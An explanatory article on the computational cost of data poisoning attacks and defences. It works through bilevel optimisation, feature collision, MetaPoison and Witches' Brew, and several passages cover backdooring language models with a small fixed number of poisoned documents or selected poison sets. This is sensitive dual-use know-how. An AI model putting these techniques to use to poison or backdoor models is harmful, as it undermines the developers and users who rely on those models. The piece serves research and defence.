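# The computational cost of data poisoning attacks and defences

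## What is data poisoning, and what are its costs?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker changes or adds examples so that the trained model behaves as they want. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), dates the first known attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, image classifiers, malware detectors, speech recognisers and language models, mostly in the laboratory. Outsiders have also poisoned a few systems in real use.

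A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, from thousands in a simple spam filter to billions in a language model. The training data are examples of what the function should do, such as photographs of road signs, each labelled with the sign's name. A loss function measures the model's mistakes on those examples as a single number, which is higher when the answers are worse. The training program repeatedly picks a small batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss (the direction in which a change to the parameters raises the loss fastest) and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction. This update is written θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters, L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. One pass through all the data is an epoch, and an image classifier is typically trained for dozens or hundreds of epochs. The procedure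 doesn't check whether an example has been tampered with, so a poisoned example moves the parameters in the same way as a clean one.

### What attackers want

An indiscriminate attack, also known as an availability attack, lowers a model's overall accuracy. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2008 attack on SpamBayes, an email filter that works from word statistics. The attackers filled spam messages with words from ordinary mail. After training on those messages, the filter also gave high spam scores to legitimate email, which made it useless.

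A targeted attack changes the model's answers on inputs the attacker chose in advance and leaves its other answers unchanged. Venomave, a 2020 attack on speech recognition, makes the system misclassify one person's utterance of one digit.

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. In BadNets, the 2017 work that NIST counts as the first backdoor poisoning attack, researchers added a small patch to some of the training images and relabelled them as a class of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. The attacker has to act twice, first to alter the training data and again to show the trigger to the model when it is in use.

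Researchers usually measure targeted attacks and backdoors by the attack success rate, the share of trials or inputs on which the attacker gets the intended behaviour, and indiscriminate attacks by the drop in accuracy. That drop also makes indiscriminate poisoning easier to notice, and NIST notes that ordinary performance monitoring usually detects it. A good backdoor doesn't change accuracy on normal inputs, so the same monitoring doesn't detect it.

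### Conditions that change the price

An attacker who can choose the labels can carry out a targeted attack simply by inserting several examples with the wrong label. Often, somebody else does the labelling. For instance, anyone can submit a file to a malware-scanning service, but antivirus software decides whether the file counts as malicious. The attacker then needs a clean-label attack, which makes small changes to the examples themselves while each keeps the label a human would give it. NIST considers this setting more realistic, and says that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples.

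How the victim trains the model matters just as much. Training from scratch starts with random values and sets all the parameters. Fine-tuning adjusts an already trained model on a smaller dataset, sometimes changing only the last layer. If the earlier layers stay fixed, the attacker can study them and make poisoned images whose internal representation is close to that of the target image. This method, called feature collision, avoids most of the heavy computation. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reports that it fails completely once training also updates the earlier layers. For language models, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that pre-training, fine-tuning and preference alignment (which fits the model's answers to human preferences) each give an attacker a separate opportunity to attack.

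The poison budget is how much of the training data the attacker controls, given as a share or as a number of examples. Work on image classifiers usually states a share, and Cinà and colleagues call anything up to 10% small. If the clean data grows tenfold while the number of poisoned examples stays the same, the attacker's share falls to about a tenth. The difference between a share and a count has become important with language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), about 250 documents were enough for a simple backdoor. They made up 0.00016% of the data in the largest training run, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

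### What the attacker pays

Three bills come due: for computing the poison, for placing it in the data, and for learning enough about the victim.

The computation needed to poison data ranges from almost none to more than most attackers could obtain. A laptop is enough to paste a fixed trigger onto images. Finding the best possible poison is a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem whose objective depends on the solution of a second one, in this case training the model. In principle, every candidate change to the poison requires a new training run, so researchers use approximations. MetaPoison (2020) simulates stretches of training on a collection of networks, and according to Goldblum and colleagues it needs many graphics processors to run efficiently. Witches' Brew, from the same year, only adjusts the poison to push the model's parameters in the direction the attacker wants. This takes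 little enough computation to attack models trained from scratch on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs. Other researchers train a generative model to produce poison. The training takes a lot of computation, but each poisoned image then requires only a single pass through the generator.

A newer use of computation in poisoning attacks is choosing which poisoned examples to insert. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) fixed the trigger, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples in three backdoor settings on LLaMA-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. When they varied only which poisoned examples went in, the attack success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. Finding a strong set is hard because a pool of 900 candidates contains about 10²¹ different sets of nine, and the only direct way to measure one set is to fine-tune the model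 on it and test the result. A practical attacker can do a few hundred such runs. The team used theirs to train a small model that predicts how well a set will work, then ranked millions of sets with it and tested only the most promising. Their attack success rate was on average 30 percentage points higher than that of the strongest methods that rate examples one at a time. So an attacker who cannot place more poison can sometimes use more computing time instead, and a test with randomly chosen poison can make a model look much safer than it is.

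Placing the poison takes money, time or access, and computing power does little to help. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish passive placement, where the attacker leaves data on the web for a crawler to collect, from active placement, where the attacker sends data directly to whoever is gathering it. The effort required varies enormously. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) estimates that it costs about $60 to poison 0.01% (about 40,000 images) of LAION-400M, a public collection of some 400 million captioned images. Attackers who wanted to poison Gmail's spam filter in the 2010s sent millions of emails. If a company trains only on its own records, an attacker may have to break in or bribe an employee.

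Of the things an attack requires, the attacker's knowledge of the victim is the easiest for a paper to leave out. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the victim, including the training data, architecture and training procedure. This assumption suits a worst-case test, but most real attackers lack that knowledge and have to compute their poison on a surrogate model, which they train or download to stand in for the victim's. Attacks made this way suffer a severe drop in performance, which *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) notes in explaining its choice of the white-box setting. Attackers can recover part of the loss by making poison that works on many different surrogates at once, since it is more likely to work on an unknown model too, but running more surrogates takes more computation.

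The attacker may also need to know the exact input that the model will see. Cinà and colleagues object that some targeted attacks optimise the poison against one test photograph and then measure success on that same photograph. A camera in the street would take a slightly different picture, in different light, and the attack might not work on it.

### What the defender pays

Defences also take computing time, before and during training. Sanitisation means finding and removing suspicious examples from the training data. An early method adds an example to the training set, trains a model, and removes the example if accuracy falls. Testing a million examples one at a time this way would take about a million training runs. Later methods look for outliers instead and need much less computation. Some ways of checking a finished model also need a lot of computation. One trains a second model to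 recognise backdoored models, and NIST objects that this training requires thousands of other models, some clean and some poisoned.

Other defences add computation to every prediction. A developer can split the data into parts, train a separate model on each and combine their predictions by voting, so that a few poisoned examples can change only a few votes. Several certified defences use this method to prove that a prediction cannot change while the number of poisoned examples stays below a bound. All the models have to run for each prediction, and for a service with millions of users this can easily take more computation than the extra training.

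Lost accuracy is harder to price. Differential privacy is a training method that limits the influence of any single example, including a poisoned one, but NIST warns that the resulting models may be less accurate. Cinà and colleagues find that stronger regularisation, a penalty that keeps the model simple, increases resistance to poisoning but slightly worsens results on clean data. Users notice the lower accuracy even when nobody is attacking the model.

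Finally, many defences need a set of examples that the defender knows to be clean. Developers collect data from strangers largely because gathering and labelling their own takes too much time and money, so requiring trusted data brings back the expense that developers were trying to avoid. Papers tend to list this requirement as an assumption without estimating that expense.

### Units, and why timings rarely compare

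The most common unit for large computations is the GPU-hour, one hour of computing on one graphics processor. Eight processors running for three hours use 24 GPU-hours. The unit doesn't account for differences between processors, and a current data-centre chip does many times as much arithmetic in an hour as a gaming card from 2017. Seconds suit small jobs, such as checking one input, but also depend on the hardware. Dollars can measure the cost of things that have no running time, such as an internet domain, though prices change from year to year.

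Equivalent epochs express running time as a multiple of the time one ordinary epoch takes on the same machine, which partly corrects for differences in hardware. A defence that takes as long as three epochs adds 1.5% to a 200-epoch training run but doubles the length of a three-epoch fine-tuning run. Muhamed and colleagues count complete fine-tune-and-test runs. These counts can also be compared across machines, but one run on a model with 8 billion parameters takes far more computation than one run on a small classifier.

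Two published timings are rarely comparable, even in the same unit, because the dataset, model and poison budget differ. Some papers include the time taken to train the surrogate models, and others leave it out. Success rates also differ. If the attacker can keep retrying, an attack that takes 2 GPU-hours and works one time in ten needs 20 GPU-hours per success on average, while one that takes 10 GPU-hours and works nine times in ten needs about 11.

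Converting everything to one processor would not fix this, because the ranking of attacks can change with the dataset. Goldblum and colleagues describe a benchmark of targeted attacks in which Witches' Brew did best on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, when the victim trained from scratch. Bullseye Polytope, a feature-collision method, beat it on the larger images of Tiny-ImageNet. The ranking by compute per success could therefore change too. For defences, Cinà and colleagues found in 2022 that no coherent common benchmark existed.

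### Why cost matters to the threat

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) states that people carry out attacks only if the benefit exceeds the cost, and apply defences only if these cost less than the expected damage from an attack. If a successful attack is worth B to the attacker and has probability p of succeeding, pB must exceed the combined cost of computing, placement and knowledge. If the victim has probability q of suffering a loss L, a defence that prevents the whole loss is worth buying only if it costs less than qL. Nobody knows q accurately, which makes it easy for a company to treat it as zero.

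An attack can therefore work in a paper but require more access to the training data than a real attacker has. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, between April and July 2023. Of these, 71.6% said that third parties had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said that the data were publicly accessible. In an earlier review, 13 of the 16 poisoning papers assumed that the attacker controlled 10–30% of the training set, and the other three assumed more. Fewer than 10.7% of the survey respondents took 10–30% of their data from public sources, which an outsider might be able to tamper with.

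The survey does not show that the other companies are safe. Some respondents whose final training set was closed to outsiders had still taken most of its data from public sources, and 48.1% of all respondents fine-tuned third-party models, which could already be poisoned. The survey also predates the evidence that a small fixed number of documents can be enough to poison a language model. Its figures do suggest that the large amounts of poisoned data assumed in older papers are a poor guide to how much an outsider can insert.

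A defender has to protect every model each time it trains, and often every answer it gives, while an attacker can pick one victim and do the computation once. A company may still reject a defence that stops nearly every known backdoor if it doubles the cost of training or lowers accuracy by two percentage points, especially if the company has never knowingly suffered an attack.

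## Why is an optimal attack expensive to compute?

The best possible poison is expensive to find because it is the solution of a bilevel problem, and judging any candidate exactly means training a model on it. For an indiscriminate attack with one poisoned example x, the attacker wants to

maximise V(θ*(x)) over x, where θ*(x) is the θ that minimises L(θ, x).

The inner problem, minimising L, is the victim's ordinary training on a dataset that includes the poison. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses x to maximise V, the trained model's loss on validation data, which are clean examples the attacker has set aside to measure the damage. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead minimises the loss on chosen inputs paired with the wrong answers they want, and the inner problem stays the same. Most attacks also limit x, for instance to valid pixel values or to changes that a person wouldn't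 notice.

### The gradient through training

With the gradient of V, an attacker could improve the poison in small steps instead of trying changes at random. But x affects V only through θ*, and for most models no formula gives θ* directly. The way round this uses a property of finished training. At θ*, the gradient of the training loss is zero, since otherwise another step would lower the loss further. This holds for every x, so when x moves a little, θ* has to move by exactly the amount that keeps the gradient at zero. Differentiating the condition ∂L/∂θ = 0 gives that amount:

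dθ*/dx = −(∂²L/∂x∂θ) H⁻¹.

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. The chain rule then gives the implicit gradient:

dV/dx = −(∂²L/∂x∂θ) H⁻¹ (∂V/∂θ).

The first factor, the cross-derivative, measures how much a small change in the poison changes the training loss's gradient with respect to each parameter. The inverse Hessian converts this into a change in the trained parameters, which is small for parameters that the rest of the data tightly constrain. The last factor measures how much the change in parameters raises the validation loss.

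A model with one parameter shows how this works. Suppose θ is an estimate of a mean, the clean training points are 0, 1 and 2, the poison is at x = 3, and each point adds half its squared distance from θ to the training loss. The loss is lowest at the average of the four points, so θ* = 1.5. Each point adds 1 to the second derivative, so H = 4, and the cross-derivative is −1. With one validation point at 1, the validation loss V is ½(1.5 − 1)² = 0.125 and its derivative with respect to θ is 0.5. The implicit gradient is therefore −(−1) × ¼ × 0.5 = 0.125, which is positive, so the attacker should move the poison to the right. At x = 4 the estimate becomes 1.75 and the validation loss rises to 0.281. This increase of 0.156 is slightly larger than the gradient of 0.125 because the gradient grows as the poison moves right. With 1,000 clean points, H would be 1,001 and the same poison would barely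 move the estimate.

In this example, the attacker can move the poison without limit. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) had the same problem in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* and had to limit how far their poison could move. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the widest margin it can find, and only the training points at or inside the margin determine the boundary. They copied a training image, gave the copy the wrong label, and then changed it in small fixed steps along the gradient, updating the SVM after each step. They tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images, with 100 training images per test. In the runs they chose as illustrations, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Results varied widely when they repeated the experiment with new samples and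 more poison, which they attributed to the small datasets.

Their attack could also fail to find the best poison, because V generally has many separate peaks as a function of x and following the gradient leads only to a nearby one. "Optimal" in this literature therefore usually means that the attacker optimised the poison, without proving that no better one exists.

### Why the exact gradient does not scale

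Inverting the Hessian takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters and memory proportional to the square of that number (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017, *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*). Doubling the number of parameters therefore multiplies the time by eight and the memory by four.

A linear classifier for MNIST digits has 785 parameters, one for each pixel and one to shift the boundary. Its Hessian has about 616,000 entries and takes up 2.5 megabytes as 32-bit numbers. An image classifier with 11 million parameters, small by current standards, has a Hessian with 1.21 × 10¹⁴ entries, which take up about 484 terabytes. Inverting it would take on the order of 10²¹ arithmetic operations. A processor that sustained 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about five months to give the attacker the gradient for one small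 step. For a language model with 8 billion parameters, the Hessian alone would take up about 256 million terabytes.

The derivation also assumes that training has reached a point where the gradient is zero and that H has an inverse. Linear models with a suitable convex loss meet both conditions. Developers usually stop training a neural network well before its gradient reaches zero, so the formula can give an attacker a wrong direction even with unlimited memory.

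### Two ways round the inverse

The formula uses the inverse only in the product H⁻¹(∂V/∂θ), which is a vector v with one number per parameter. An attacker can find v without computing the inverse by solving Hv = ∂V/∂θ, which in the example above is 4v = 0.5. The method of conjugate gradients solves such equations by repeatedly improving a guess, and each improvement requires only the product of H with some vector. To compute that product without building H, the attacker takes the gradient of the training loss at θ and again after nudging θ slightly along the vector, then divides the difference by the size of the nudge. Each vector for the 11-million-parameter model takes up 44 megabytes, so memory is no longer a problem. But the attacker still has to train the model almost to the exact minimum before computing each gradient, and Muñoz-González and colleagues warn that stopping too early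 makes the gradient inaccurate.

Unrolling doesn't require the model to reach a minimum, because it follows the steps that training actually took. It treats training as a fixed sequence of T updates and differentiates back through them, just as ordinary training differentiates back through the layers of a network. But a straightforward implementation stores the parameters from every step, which takes 440 gigabytes for 11 million parameters and 10,000 steps.

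Back-gradient optimisation, which Muñoz-González and colleagues adapted from methods for tuning training settings, recomputes the earlier parameters during the backward pass instead of storing them. After each step of differentiation, it adds back the update that training had subtracted. Time grows in proportion to the number of training steps, T, but memory does not depend on T. The method works only if training is smooth enough to retrace. Their version uses the gradient at the later parameters in place of the gradient at the earlier ones, so large steps would make the reconstructed parameters differ from the originals. They also kept T small, between 60 and 200 in the experiments with simpler models.

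*Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (Mehra and Hamm, 2019) instead optimises the poison and the parameters together, penalising any non-zero gradient of the training loss and gradually raising the penalty. The table shows how the computational cost of one gradient grows under each method, based on the analyses by Muñoz-González and colleagues and by Mehra and Hamm. Here p is the number of parameters, d the number of values in the poison (such as pixels), T the number of training updates and c the computation needed for one gradient or Hessian-vector product.

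| Method | Time grows with | Memory grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse | p³ | p² |
| Approximate solution of Hv = ∂V/∂θ | c × T | d + p |
| Unrolling with every step stored | c × T | d + p × T |
| Back-gradient unrolling | c × T | d + p |
| Penalty method | c × T | d + p |

These growth rates don't measure how accurate each gradient is or include the outer loop, in which the attacker retrains after every change to the poison. Muñoz-González and colleagues optimise one poisoned example at a time, which multiplies the work further. For example, 75 poisoned images with 50 steps each would require 3,750 training runs. At one GPU-hour per run, the attack would take 3,750 GPU-hours, not counting the backward passes.

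Reducing the computation needed for gradients didn't immediately produce an effective attack on deep networks. On a spam dataset with 100 training emails, the back-gradient attack raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30% when the attacker controlled 15% of the data, and that of a small neural network to 25%. The researchers then attacked a convolutional network, a type of image classifier, with more than 450,000 parameters. Adding ten poisoned images to 1,000 training digits barely changed its error rate. In the same setting, ten images made for logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, raised its error from 2% to 4.3%. This is weak evidence that deep networks resist poisoning, because the test used a poison budget of about 1% and only three digits to tell apart. It does show that an attacker can compute the gradient and still do very little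 damage. The researchers reported no running times, so the amount of computation per percentage point of added error is unknown.

Five years later, Cinà and colleagues still judged the bilevel approach too computationally demanding for modern networks with millions of parameters, even with Hessian-vector products and conjugate gradients. They also described it as the only approach that worked against models trained from scratch, so researchers kept looking for versions that need less computation. These include MetaPoison, Witches' Brew and more recent work that computes metagradients through whole training runs.

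### What NP-hardness adds

The discussion so far concerns the computation needed for one step towards better poison. Computer scientists have also studied how hard it is to find the best possible poison. A method runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

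Even when an attacker can change only labels, choosing the most damaging flips is NP-hard, a result that the survey by Cinà and colleagues credits to Xiao and others (2012). Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for targeted attacks in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*. They considered the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits all the training labels and also gives the attacker's answer on one test point. Deciding whether that number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, meaning that it is both NP-hard and in NP.

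The proof starts from a known hard problem, vertex cover, which asks for the smallest set of points in a network that touches every line between points. It turns each point and each line into a training example. To change the test answer, the attacker must then flip the label of at least one end of every line whose own label stays the same. Anyone who could quickly find the fewest flips could therefore quickly find the smallest cover.

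*Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) proves that bilevel problems are NP-hard even when both levels are linear, using the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items under a weight limit. According to *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025), the linear case stays NP-complete even when the outer problem has a single variable. *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* (Bolte, Lê and colleagues, 2024) places bilevel problems with polynomial functions one level above NP, where even checking a proposed solution may be hard. By analogy, an attacker in deep learning would have to verify that the victim's training had found its lowest possible loss. Bolte and colleagues conclude that progress depends on assuming a well-behaved inner problem.

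NP-hardness does not mean that a particular attack takes a lot of computation. Unless P = NP, it only rules out a polynomial-time method that solves every instance exactly, as *Complexity of near-optimal robust versions of multilevel optimization problems* (2020) explains. The mean-estimation example is a bilevel problem, but it can be solved by hand. An attacker also doesn't need the fewest possible flips if a few more would go unnoticed. Conversely, a polynomial-time problem can be infeasible in practice, such as inverting the Hessian of a model with 11 million parameters.

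Although Gupta and colleagues proved their problem NP-complete, they could still compute upper bounds on the number of label flips needed for 15 datasets, the largest with 80,136 training examples. They trained linear classifiers to strongly favour the attacker's answer on the test point, then counted how many of the original labels the best one got wrong. This took less than two minutes per test point on average, using an eight-core processor with 30 gigabytes of memory. The average bound ranged from about 1% to 31% of the training labels. For one handwritten 0, changing two labels was enough to allow a classifier that labelled it a 4.

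The faster computation leaves the minimum number of flips uncertain. On the largest dataset, of census records, the average upper bound was 2,542 flips and the average lower bound, which took up to four minutes per point to compute, was 87. The true minimum could be anywhere in between. Even if a classifier that gives the attacker's answer exists, the victim's training may not choose it. Flipping the labels and retraining produced the intended answer for the test point in 17% of cases on the digits dataset and in nearly all cases on a dataset of tweets, where the attack changed about a quarter of the labels.

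*Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) gives a general proof that defenders cannot rely on computational hardness, because there are polynomial-time poisoning attacks that never use a wrong label. For a fixed drop in the learner's reliability, the number of examples these attacks must poison grows with the square root of the number of training examples, so the required share shrinks as the dataset grows. The theorem gives no running times, and a polynomial-time attack can still take years.

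### A nine-second attack on linear models

If poison can be effective without being optimal, an attacker might skip the bilevel problem. *The Hammer and the Nut* (Cinà, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) tested this on SVMs and logistic regression. The method doesn't train the victim's model or need its training data. It uses a separate sample of similar images to estimate where the images of one class lie most densely, and creates poison there with the label of another class. To shorten the search, it builds each poisoned image as a weighted mixture of existing ones. About 15 weights were enough for MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, and 30 for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 colour values.

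The team compared it with two bilevel attacks, the 2012 method for SVMs and a later adaptation of it for logistic regression. For each pair of classes, they added 100 poisoned images to 400 clean ones on MNIST, and 75 to 300 on CIFAR-10, so 20% of the training set was poisoned. The timings below all come from this 2021 study and are averages over five runs on an Intel Xeon E5-2690 v3 processor. The setting C controls regularisation, which is weaker at C = 100 than at C = 1.

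| Victim model | Classes | Bilevel attack, C = 1 | Bilevel attack, C = 100 | Density method, either C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | MNIST 4 and 0 | 123 s | 149 s | 11 s |
| SVM | MNIST 9 and 8 | 132 s | 168 s | 11 s |
| SVM | CIFAR-10 frog and ship | 116 s | 40 s | 7 s |
| SVM | CIFAR-10 horse and ship | 79 s | 47 s | 6 s |
| Logistic regression | MNIST 4 and 0 | 261 s | 460 s | 11 s |
| Logistic regression | MNIST 9 and 8 | 285 s | 458 s | 11 s |
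| Logistic regression | CIFAR-10 frog and ship | 16,851 s | 6,386 s | 9 s |
| Logistic regression | CIFAR-10 horse and ship | 17,789 s | 7,030 s | 7 s |

The bilevel attack on logistic regression took about 4 hours and 40 minutes on the CIFAR-10 frog and ship pair with C = 1, while the density method took nine seconds. Cinà and colleagues found that the two methods did comparable damage to accuracy, and that the density method sometimes did more when regularisation was weak. Across both CIFAR-10 pairs, the bilevel attack on logistic regression took roughly 700 to 2,600 times as long as the density method. For SVMs it took only 6 to 17 times as long, and few attackers would care about the difference between 40 seconds and seven.

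The gap between the two models probably comes from the matrix each attack uses. Logistic regression has one parameter per input value, so moving from MNIST to CIFAR-10 makes its Hessian almost four times as wide. If the work grows with the cube of the width, it should increase about 60-fold. With C = 1, the running time rose by a factor of 62 to 64, but with C = 100 it rose only about 14-fold, so matrix size can't be the whole explanation. For an SVM, the matrix covers only the training points on the margin, and their number doesn't have to grow with the number of pixels. The study didn't time conjugate gradients or back-gradient unrolling, so its largest ratios apply to particular implementations and are little evidence of how fast a bilevel attack could be.

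The density method succeeds because a linear classifier's boundary is a single flat surface. Once examples labelled "ship" sit in the middle of the frogs, no flat surface can separate the two labels, and the compromise reached in training moves the boundary for every other image as well. The method also worked on an SVM that classified three digits instead of two, but that model was still linear. A deep network can bend its boundary around a cluster of mislabelled images, or memorise them, and leave most of its other answers unchanged. To damage a deep network, the poison must be designed around how the network's many layers change during training, which the density method does not take into account.

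## What does it cost to control a model's answer to a chosen input?

Published figures for a targeted attack on a deep network range from 40 seconds on one GPU to more than 500 GPU-days. An attacker who controls the labels needs hardly any computation, but clean-label attacks, in which the labels stay correct, take far more. To keep the poisoned images looking almost unchanged, researchers limit the change in each pixel value, usually to 8 or 16 on a scale from 0 to 255.

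Let the adversarial loss A(θ) be the model's loss on the target image with the attacker's answer as the label. The attacker wants the victim's training to end at parameters where A is low. Computing exactly how the poison affects those parameters raises the Hessian problem, so attackers approximate the effect. Between 2018 and 2020, better approximations first made clean-label targeted attacks possible against networks trained from scratch, then reduced the computation they needed to a practical level.

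### Feature collision

The last layer of a classifier works on features, the numbers that the earlier layers compute from an image. Poison Frogs, which Shafahi, Huang and colleagues published in 2018, attacks those features directly and doesn't simulate training at all. Write f(x) for the features of image x. To make a model call one particular bird a dog, the attacker starts from an ordinary photograph of a dog and searches for a nearby image x that minimises

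‖f(x) − f(t)‖²,

the squared distance between its features and those of the target bird, t. A person still sees a dog and labels it as one. When the victim fine-tunes the last layer, that layer learns to answer "dog" for these features, and the bird has almost the same ones.

Convex Polytope (2019) loosens the requirement so that the poisoned images only have to surround the target in feature space. This is enough because the last layer is linear. If it scores "dog" above "bird" for every surrounding image, it must do the same for any weighted average of them, including the target. Bullseye Polytope (2020) tries to put the target at the centre, so that it stays surrounded even if the victim's features differ slightly from the surrogate's.

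*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, in its September 2026 revision, gives running times for all three on an RTX 4090 graphics card. The attacked model was a ResNet-18, a common image classifier with 18 layers. Its earlier layers stayed fixed while a new last layer was trained on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. One attack took 40 seconds with Poison Frogs, 100 seconds with Bullseye Polytope and more than an hour with Convex Polytope, which the researchers therefore left out of their experiments. On the A100 and the RTX 6000, Poison Frogs took 60–63 seconds and Bullseye Polytope 66–72 seconds, so the ratio between two methods' running times can change with the machine.

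All three depend on f staying the same. When the victim trains from scratch, f starts out random and training fits it to all the data, including the poison. The poisoned dog differs from an ordinary dog only by faint changes that the attacker tuned to a different network's features, so the new network need not give it the bird's features. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) tested feature collision against networks trained from scratch and had no success at any poison budget.

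These attacks seem to work less well on deeper networks. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) ran the Poison Frogs and Bullseye objectives in their own attack code. On a six-layer network, with pixel changes of up to 32 steps, the success rates were 52.5% for Poison Frogs and 78.75% for Bullseye. On ResNet-18, with changes of up to 16 steps, they were 1.25% and 3.75%.

### Unrolling two steps of training

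MetaPoison went back to the bilevel problem but unrolled only two steps of training. With X for the poisoned images and α for the size of a training step, it computes

θ₁ = θ₀ − α∇L(θ₀, X)

θ₂ = θ₁ − α∇L(θ₁, X)

and then changes X in the direction that lowers A(θ₂). The earlier back-gradient attack had unrolled 60 to 200 steps and barely harmed a deep network. Huang and colleagues argue that most of the useful gradient comes from the first few steps, while later steps add numerical error and fit the poison too closely to one particular training run.

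Poison made on a single surrogate model had the same weakness, since it worked on that network at that epoch but failed on new networks. The team therefore used 24 surrogates, each at a different stage of training, and averaged A over all of them. After every change to the poison, each surrogate trained for one more epoch, and any that finished training restarted from random values. The team changed the poison 60 times in this way, so it had to work on many networks at many stages of training.

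This 2020 attack was the first clean-label attack to succeed against deep networks trained from scratch. With 1% of CIFAR-10's training images poisoned (500 of 50,000), it succeeded 40–90% of the time, depending on the network and the pair of classes. Against a fine-tuned network, its success rate reached 100% with about 25 poisoned images.

The published figures for its compute look very different. Huang and colleagues report about six GPU-hours for 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, or five if the attacker already has trained surrogates. Their main text doesn't name the processor, and their default model was a small six-layer network. Geiping and colleagues put the compute at 8,893 epochs of ordinary training, which sounds like weeks of work.

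Both counts start from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues multiply two unrolled steps by two, to account for differentiating back through them, then by 60 changes and 24 surrogates, and get 5,760 passes per poisoned image. The 500 poisoned images go through the network together with 49,500 clean ones, so this is also about 5,760 epochs. Geiping and colleagues add the epoch that each surrogate trains after every change, which brings their count to 8,640, and then the epochs needed to prepare the surrogates. They give the preparation as 253 epochs, but the numbers from 0 to 23 add up to 276. Their total should therefore be 8,916, about 0.3% higher than the one they print.

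Six hours divided by 8,916 epochs is 2.4 seconds per epoch, which is plausible for a small network on tiny images. The same number of epochs would take 74 hours on a network that needed 30 seconds for each. The two accounts are therefore compatible, although the epoch count is probably too high. It doubles even the surrogates' ordinary training, which the attack never differentiates back through. Preparing the surrogates also took about one of the six hours but makes up only 3% of the epochs.

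Huang and colleagues also say that MetaPoison needs a similar amount of computation to Poison Frogs, which reported 12,000 passes per poisoned image. That comparison understates MetaPoison's computation, because a Poison Frogs pass doesn't involve the clean data. At a 1% budget, MetaPoison processes 99 clean images for every poisoned one, so its 5,760 passes come to 576,000 image passes per poisoned image, 48 times the Poison Frogs figure.

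### Matching gradients on one model

All five authors of MetaPoison also worked on Witches' Brew, which appeared later in 2020 and doesn't unroll training at all. It starts from the crude attack of inserting the target with the wrong label. That attack works because the mislabelled image adds ∇A to the training gradient, so ordinary training lowers A. An attacker who can't insert the mislabelled image can try to produce the same gradient with correctly labelled ones. Witches' Brew therefore takes one trained model, keeps its parameters θ fixed, and changes the poisoned images to minimise

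1 − cos(∇A(θ), g(θ)),

where g is the sum of the training gradients of the poisoned images. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose a model has two parameters, ∇A is (1, 0) and g is (0.6, 0.8), so the cosine is 0.6. A training step of size 0.1 against g changes the parameters by (−0.06, −0.08) and lowers A by about 0.06. The victim takes this step only to improve the model's answers on some dogs, but the step also makes the model more likely to give the bird the wrong label.

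MetaPoison has to simulate training because its objective is the value of A after some training. Gradient matching only concerns the direction of a single step, which the attacker can compute from one set of parameters. Neither of the gradients being matched involves the clean images, so the attacker doesn't need the rest of the training set. They can also use a published model that somebody else trained.

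The weak point is that the attacker has matched the gradients at only one set of parameters, while the victim's parameters keep changing during training. Geiping and colleagues give a partial argument for why one is enough. If the attacker could change the images without limit, the best poison would be a copy of the target, whose gradient matches at every θ. Small changes move an image part of the way towards that copy. Using the cosine also helps because it ignores the length of the gradients, which varies greatly over training. When the team trained a ResNet-18 on poisoned data, the average alignment with ∇A stayed positive throughout. On clean data it turned negative, meaning that normal training moved the model away from the attacker's goal.

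They also prove that if the gradients stay aligned and the training steps are small enough, A falls at every step and its gradient shrinks towards zero. However, the attack aligns the gradients at only one point. The evidence that they stay aligned for the rest of training is experimental.

Random cropping and flipping of images, which most developers use to get more varied training examples from their data, cut the first version's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 32.5%. Applying the same random changes while making the poison raised the rate to 91.25%, still with a single surrogate.

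The standard recipe takes 250 optimisation steps from each of eight random starting points and keeps the best result. At a 1% budget, this sends as many images through the network as 20 epochs of training. Each pass takes more work than in ordinary training because the attacker has to differentiate the gradient, but 20 is still far below 8,916. Cutting the 250 steps to 50 lowered the success rate from 91% to 40%, so an attacker can't reduce the computation much further this way.

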